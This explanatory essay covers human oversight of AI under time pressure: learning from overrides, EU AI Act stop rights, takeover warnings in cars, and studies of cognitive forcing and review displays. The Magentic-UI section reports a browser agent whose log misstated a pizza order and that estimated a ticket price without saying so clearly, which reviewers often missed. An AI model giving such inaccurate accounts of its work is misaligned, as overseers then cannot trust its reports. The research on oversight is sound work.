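In the driving example, suppose any delay between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds is equally likely. The blame is then split equally among the 16 decisions made 8 to 23 steps back, so the mistake, 16 steps back, gets 1/16 of it, or about 6%. That share is small, but the mistake would have got none if all the blame had gone to the latest decision.

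If the car makes the same mistake on many different drives, the system can learn to identify it, because the mistake receives some blame every time while the decisions around it vary. Spreading the blame turns much of the bias into random error, which more data can reduce. The method works less well if the same harmless action always accompanies the mistake, because the system can't tell which of them the person objected to.

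It also depends on a realistic estimate of the delay. At 20 decisions a second, the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds corresponds to about 54 steps, far above the range of 8 to 23. Holding a device would add about 27 more. Delays are also longer when the situation is less urgent, so a system with one fixed estimate would assign blame to the wrong step, by an amount that varies with the situation. Takeover times may also understate the delay, because timing starts when the danger appears or the car asks for help, which may be well after the decision that caused the danger.

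A more recent method uses an override to train the system for situations it has not reached yet. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Haoyuan Cai, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou (2025) predict where the system would have gone if the person had not taken over. They then train it to prefer the person's action to its own in those predicted situations as well as in the current one. In simulated driving and robot tasks, this reduced the human help the system needed.

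Predicting more steps ahead covers more of the dangerous situations that the person prevented, but the action that was right at the moment of the override becomes less likely to be right later. A driver who swerves to avoid a parked car does not want the car to keep swerving. The method also does not look backward for the original mistake, so it solves a different problem from TAMER's. If the override was a hasty error, the method would copy it into several future situations.

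Yigit Korkmaz and Erdem Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model how people decide whether to intervene, so that their system can learn both when people intervene and when they do nothing. This is more careful than treating inaction as approval, but inaction is informative only if the person would have intervened had something gone wrong. A driver who is looking at her phone does nothing whatever the car does, so the system would need to know whether she was watching to learn correctly from her inaction.

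### A right to stop the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives people the power to stop a high-risk system or reverse its output, but no minimum time in which to judge whether they should. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Besides remaining aware of automation bias, the people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

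- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it
- bring it to a halt in a safe state when they stop it

For some systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Two checks help most when the reviewers make different mistakes, so the second may add little if both reviewers are rushed and trust the same machine.

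These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars largely to separate vehicle rules.

The wording on automation bias requires awareness, which may not be enough. Developers who knew of incidents involving AI agents were no more careful about approving agents' actions than those who did not. The requirement for effective oversight is broader, and a regulator could argue that a system fails it if people have no time to understand what they are supposed to correct.

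Whether a stop button is useful when there is no time to judge depends largely on how much harm a needless stop does. Suppose an alarm is right 5% of the time, continuing in those cases would cause 100 units of harm, and stopping would always prevent it.

| What the person does after an alarm | Average cost if a needless stop costs 1 | Average cost if a needless stop costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 5 | 5 |
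| Always stops | 0.95 | 47.5 |
| Has time to judge correctly | 0 | 0 |

When a needless stop is cheap, people can prevent most of the expected loss by stopping first and investigating afterwards. When it is expensive, stopping without judging does more harm than good, and the button is valuable only to someone who has time to find out whether the alarm is real. In general, if $p$ is the chance that the alarm is right, $H$ the harm from continuing and $S$ the cost of a needless stop, it pays to stop without investigating when

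$$p > \frac{S}{S+H}$$

The threshold is about 1% in the first case and 33% in the second. Article 14's requirement for a halt "in a safe state" therefore matters a great deal, because it reduces the harm from a needless stop. Pausing an agent that is editing files usually does little harm, but a car that stops abruptly on a motorway may cause a crash.

If stopping on every alarm is the right policy, though, the machine can do that without a person and will react faster. A person is more useful for noticing dangers that set off no alarm, which takes continuous attention, or for judging doubtful alarms, which takes time.

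Some cars give drivers too little warning to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The request to take over came an average of 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Both times are shorter than the fastest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found in any condition. A driver who relied on the request would have the authority to override the car but almost no chance of doing so in time. Liang and colleagues point out that too short a warning can make the system's design partly responsible for a crash, even if the driver also wasn't watching the road.

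## Tests of ways to get better judgments from limited time

The cheapest remedy for haste is to ask people to slow down. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, compared this request with several alternatives. Their 1,748 participants answered four trick questions, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. (The answer is second, but many people say first.)

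People who saw a timer and were told to think for at least 20 seconds before each answer did no better than people who simply answered the questions (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations). People who had to write at least a sentence justifying each answer scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than those who simply answered, and people who first worked through three other trick questions with explanations scored 0.52 higher. People who did both scored 0.54 higher, hardly more than with either alone.

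The request to wait may have failed because many people ignored it. About 45% of the group answered at least one question early, although they stood to lose a small bonus. Those who waited every time scored 2.70 out of 4, compared with 2.02 for the rest, but this may be because careful people are more likely to follow instructions.

The training group answered as accurately as the group that wrote justifications, and did so faster, so better judgments don't always require more time per item. But the training questions closely resembled the test, and may mostly have taught people to look out for tricks. Isler and colleagues also warn that people who must justify a choice about morality or generosity may pick whatever looks good to others.

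### Making people take longer

*Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) describes an experiment in which 100 people had one, two, three, four or five minutes to write an opinion on the four-day working week. To enforce these times, the page hid the "submit" button until the last ten seconds and submitted the text when time ran out.

People given one minute made 1.9 distinct arguments on average, and people given three made 3.3. The fourth and fifth minutes added almost no new arguments. When the researchers set no limit, people took about three minutes on average, so extra time should mainly help those who would otherwise stop after one or two minutes.

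Each group's time included reading and typing, and everyone had to write at least 30 words. The one-minute group averaged 31 words, so they may have had time for little else. Counting arguments also doesn't show whether people would stand by their opinion.

A second experiment tested ways of encouraging people to take longer. Its 72 participants either had a fixed three and a half minutes or saw one of three prompts, such as a request to review their comment before posting. All four groups wrote comments of similar quality. The experiment had no group without encouragement, so it can't show that prompts improve comments. The researchers infer from the first experiment that quick writers would benefit, but did not test this separately. The fixed period made people feel more hurried than the prompts did, probably because it was also a deadline.

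Some dataset developers already enforce a minimum viewing time. For *KonVid-150k* (2019), a collection of videos with ratings of their quality, raters could not start another video on the page until the current one had finished. The project did not test how this rule affected the ratings. For AI-generated text, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a proposal to gray out the options until users have reviewed them. A minimum viewing time doesn't ensure that people read the text. According to the review of earlier work in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people skim when there is too little friction, but too much becomes a burden.

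Pay can work against such rules. The KonVid project set its rate so that a worker who took eight seconds per video, five to watch and three to decide, would earn $3 an hour. A worker who decided in one second would earn $4 an hour. Paying by the hour would remove this incentive to rush, but the two methods still need to be compared on the same items. Payment may also do little to improve judgments. Isler and colleagues cite research in which asking for justifications reduced the influence of a question's wording more than payment did, though other studies cast doubt on whether justifications help.

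### Asking for fewer decisions

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge. Faas and colleagues used these experiences to develop twelve recommendations for designers, which remain untested.

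The timing of decisions matters too. If an agent makes a mistake in the third of ten steps and the user checks only the final result, the agent may have to redo eight steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a mathematical model for choosing when to ask the user for confirmation. In an experiment with 48 people, confirming intermediate steps cut the time to complete a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results don't show whether people caught more of the agent's errors. Automated review and approving whole plans reduce the number of decisions people make, but the remaining decisions still need their attention.

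### Showing the evidence differently

A better display could help people find mistakes in the time they have. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs its actions in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once using the ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza with side dishes and believed the log, which listed three items in the basket when there were two.

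The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap in accuracy. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

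In the third study, the researchers added a checklist, highlights and links to the log. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display, and half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages and average confidence ratings.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
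| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display than with the ordinary log, but they missed the same number. Accuracy rose slightly only because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected when using the ordinary log.

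Speed alone is a poor measure of oversight because the fastest way to review is to accept everything unread. In this study, a reviewer who did that would have been right half the time and caught no errors. Faster checking is valuable only if people catch at least as many errors as before.

Confidence can be misleading. With the ordinary log, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so asking them to recheck their doubtful acceptances would have been useful. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The checklist's green check marks may be partly responsible, because they were based on the agent's own account and repeated any errors in the log about which requirements the agent had met.

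Only 12 people took part, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, but it fits other evidence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians tended to be more confident with an AI's support (p = 0.058), but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right. They diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

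### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts people before they accept a suggestion, for instance by making them give their own answer first or wait for the AI's. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

In one study, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used "forcing designs", which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

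| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled people's accuracy, but they still did much worse than people without any AI. It made no difference to accuracy across all questions. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Cognitive forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

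The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a compulsory wait may have helped as much as answering first. This doesn't contradict Isler and colleagues' result, because their participants could ignore the delay and had no AI suggestion to assess for themselves.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy demanding thought, a trait called need for cognition. A fully correct answer had to identify both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient alone, so people high in the trait gained more only on the harder task.

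People found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though these differences were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction could therefore end up with one that leads people to follow more of the system's mistakes. The experiment excluded 49 people who had mostly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate, so it provides little evidence about the most careless raters.

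Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric judgments of violence risk.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions that people had to answer before judging an AI's work. Their 214 participants reviewed the AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One kind of question asked what a step in the plan assumed, and the other asked what would happen if an important step changed. Some participants got both kinds and some got neither.

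People asked to consider the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people asked to consider changes to the plan (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no questions. Participants rated both questions together as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce their mistakes either.

When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result reversed, and the assumptions question was associated with less than half the odds of a correct judgment compared with no questions (p = 0.002). Tasks with planted errors also look easier in the adjusted analysis but harder in the raw figures. If the adjusted analysis accidentally counted mistakes as successes, that would explain both reversals, and the assumptions question would have helped. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence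 on whether the question helps or harms judgment.

How much effort checking takes may explain some of the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies of 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A forced pause may help people who can use it to work out an answer, but do little for those who lack the knowledge or means to check.

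### Deciding which answers count

Developers can give some answers more weight than others instead of changing how people judge. But neither response times nor consistency checks reliably identify careful raters.

Many projects test raters on cases with known answers. The KonVid raters had to stay above 70% on hidden test questions. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a set of videos for testing whether AI can anticipate danger, used a stricter entry test of 50 videos and kept seven annotators. These projects used the tests for quality control and did not measure how much the tests improved the final labels.

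A test needs enough questions to separate careful raters from careless ones. With 20 two-choice questions and a pass mark of 70%, a rater who guesses has about a 6% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of failing. An entry test also can't detect people who become careless later. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023) describes a running score over each person's last 25 answers to test clips, which could show when someone's accuracy drops.

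The KonVid test videos were all of excellent or very bad quality, so a rater who skimmed could probably pass. For value judgments, a test case needs an answer that nearly everyone would accept after thinking about it. Otherwise, the test selects raters who share the developers' opinions.

Reviewing only contested items a second time saves effort, but it fails when raters share a bias. *Social Signal Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI recognizes social signals in video and audio, uses one reviewer to resolve severe disagreements, and most labels get no second review. Suppose three hurried raters share the bias from the earlier worked example, so each picks the better answer only 29% of the time. All three will agree on about 38% of pairs, and they will be wrong on 94% of those. To detect these errors, a developer would have to review a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed.

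An "unsure" option could stop people from guessing. In the second study of Magentic-UI, participants could answer "Insufficient information to confirm", and all of them found the agent's account insufficient on at least one task. The third study allowed only "yes" or "no". Yan included "Not sure" in a final review, where participants looked again at the actions their agent had carried out. None of these studies compared judgments with and without the option, so its benefit is still hypothetical. The benefit would probably depend on whether someone with more time then examined the uncertain cases and whether raters used the option to skip work.

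### What 100 minutes can buy

A developer with money for 100 minutes of rating could buy 100 one-minute labels or 20 five-minute labels. For 20 pairs of answers, that means either five quick labels per pair, with the majority deciding, or one slow label. If each quick label is right with probability $p$ and the raters judge independently, the majority of five is right with probability

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

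The table takes most of its accuracy figures from the earlier worked example and adds a case in which haste does less harm.

| Effect of haste | One quick label is right | Majority of five quick labels is right | One slow label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little noise | 75% | 90% | 82% |
| A lot of noise | 62% | 72% | 82% |
| Bias towards the worse answer | 29% | 15% | 74% |

When haste adds noise but no bias, quick labels are the better choice if each is right more than about 69% of the time. If noise pushes their accuracy below that, slow labels are better. When haste adds enough bias to make most quick labels wrong, the majority vote of five quick labels is less accurate than a single quick label.

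In the biased case, spending all 100 minutes on quick labels for a single pair would not correct their bias, but spending the same time on 20 slow labels would give the right majority about 99% of the time.

Some tasks seem to resemble the first row. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) limited how long workers could look at pictures before classifying them, and found that combining several workers' labels largely made up for the limit. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labeling in which workers chose their own pace, those who took longer found slightly more of what was in the videos (a correlation of 0.23), but their positive labels were hardly more accurate (0.04). Both tasks involve recognizing what is in an image or video. Comparing two long chatbot answers may be much more vulnerable to bias, since hurried raters can all skip the same paragraph.

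A pilot could show which row applies. The developer would randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs quickly or slowly and collect several labels of each kind per pair. If haste adds only noise, the majority choice of the quick raters should get closer to that of the slow raters as more labels are collected. If the quick raters firmly agree on answers that the slow raters reject, buying more quick labels will not help.
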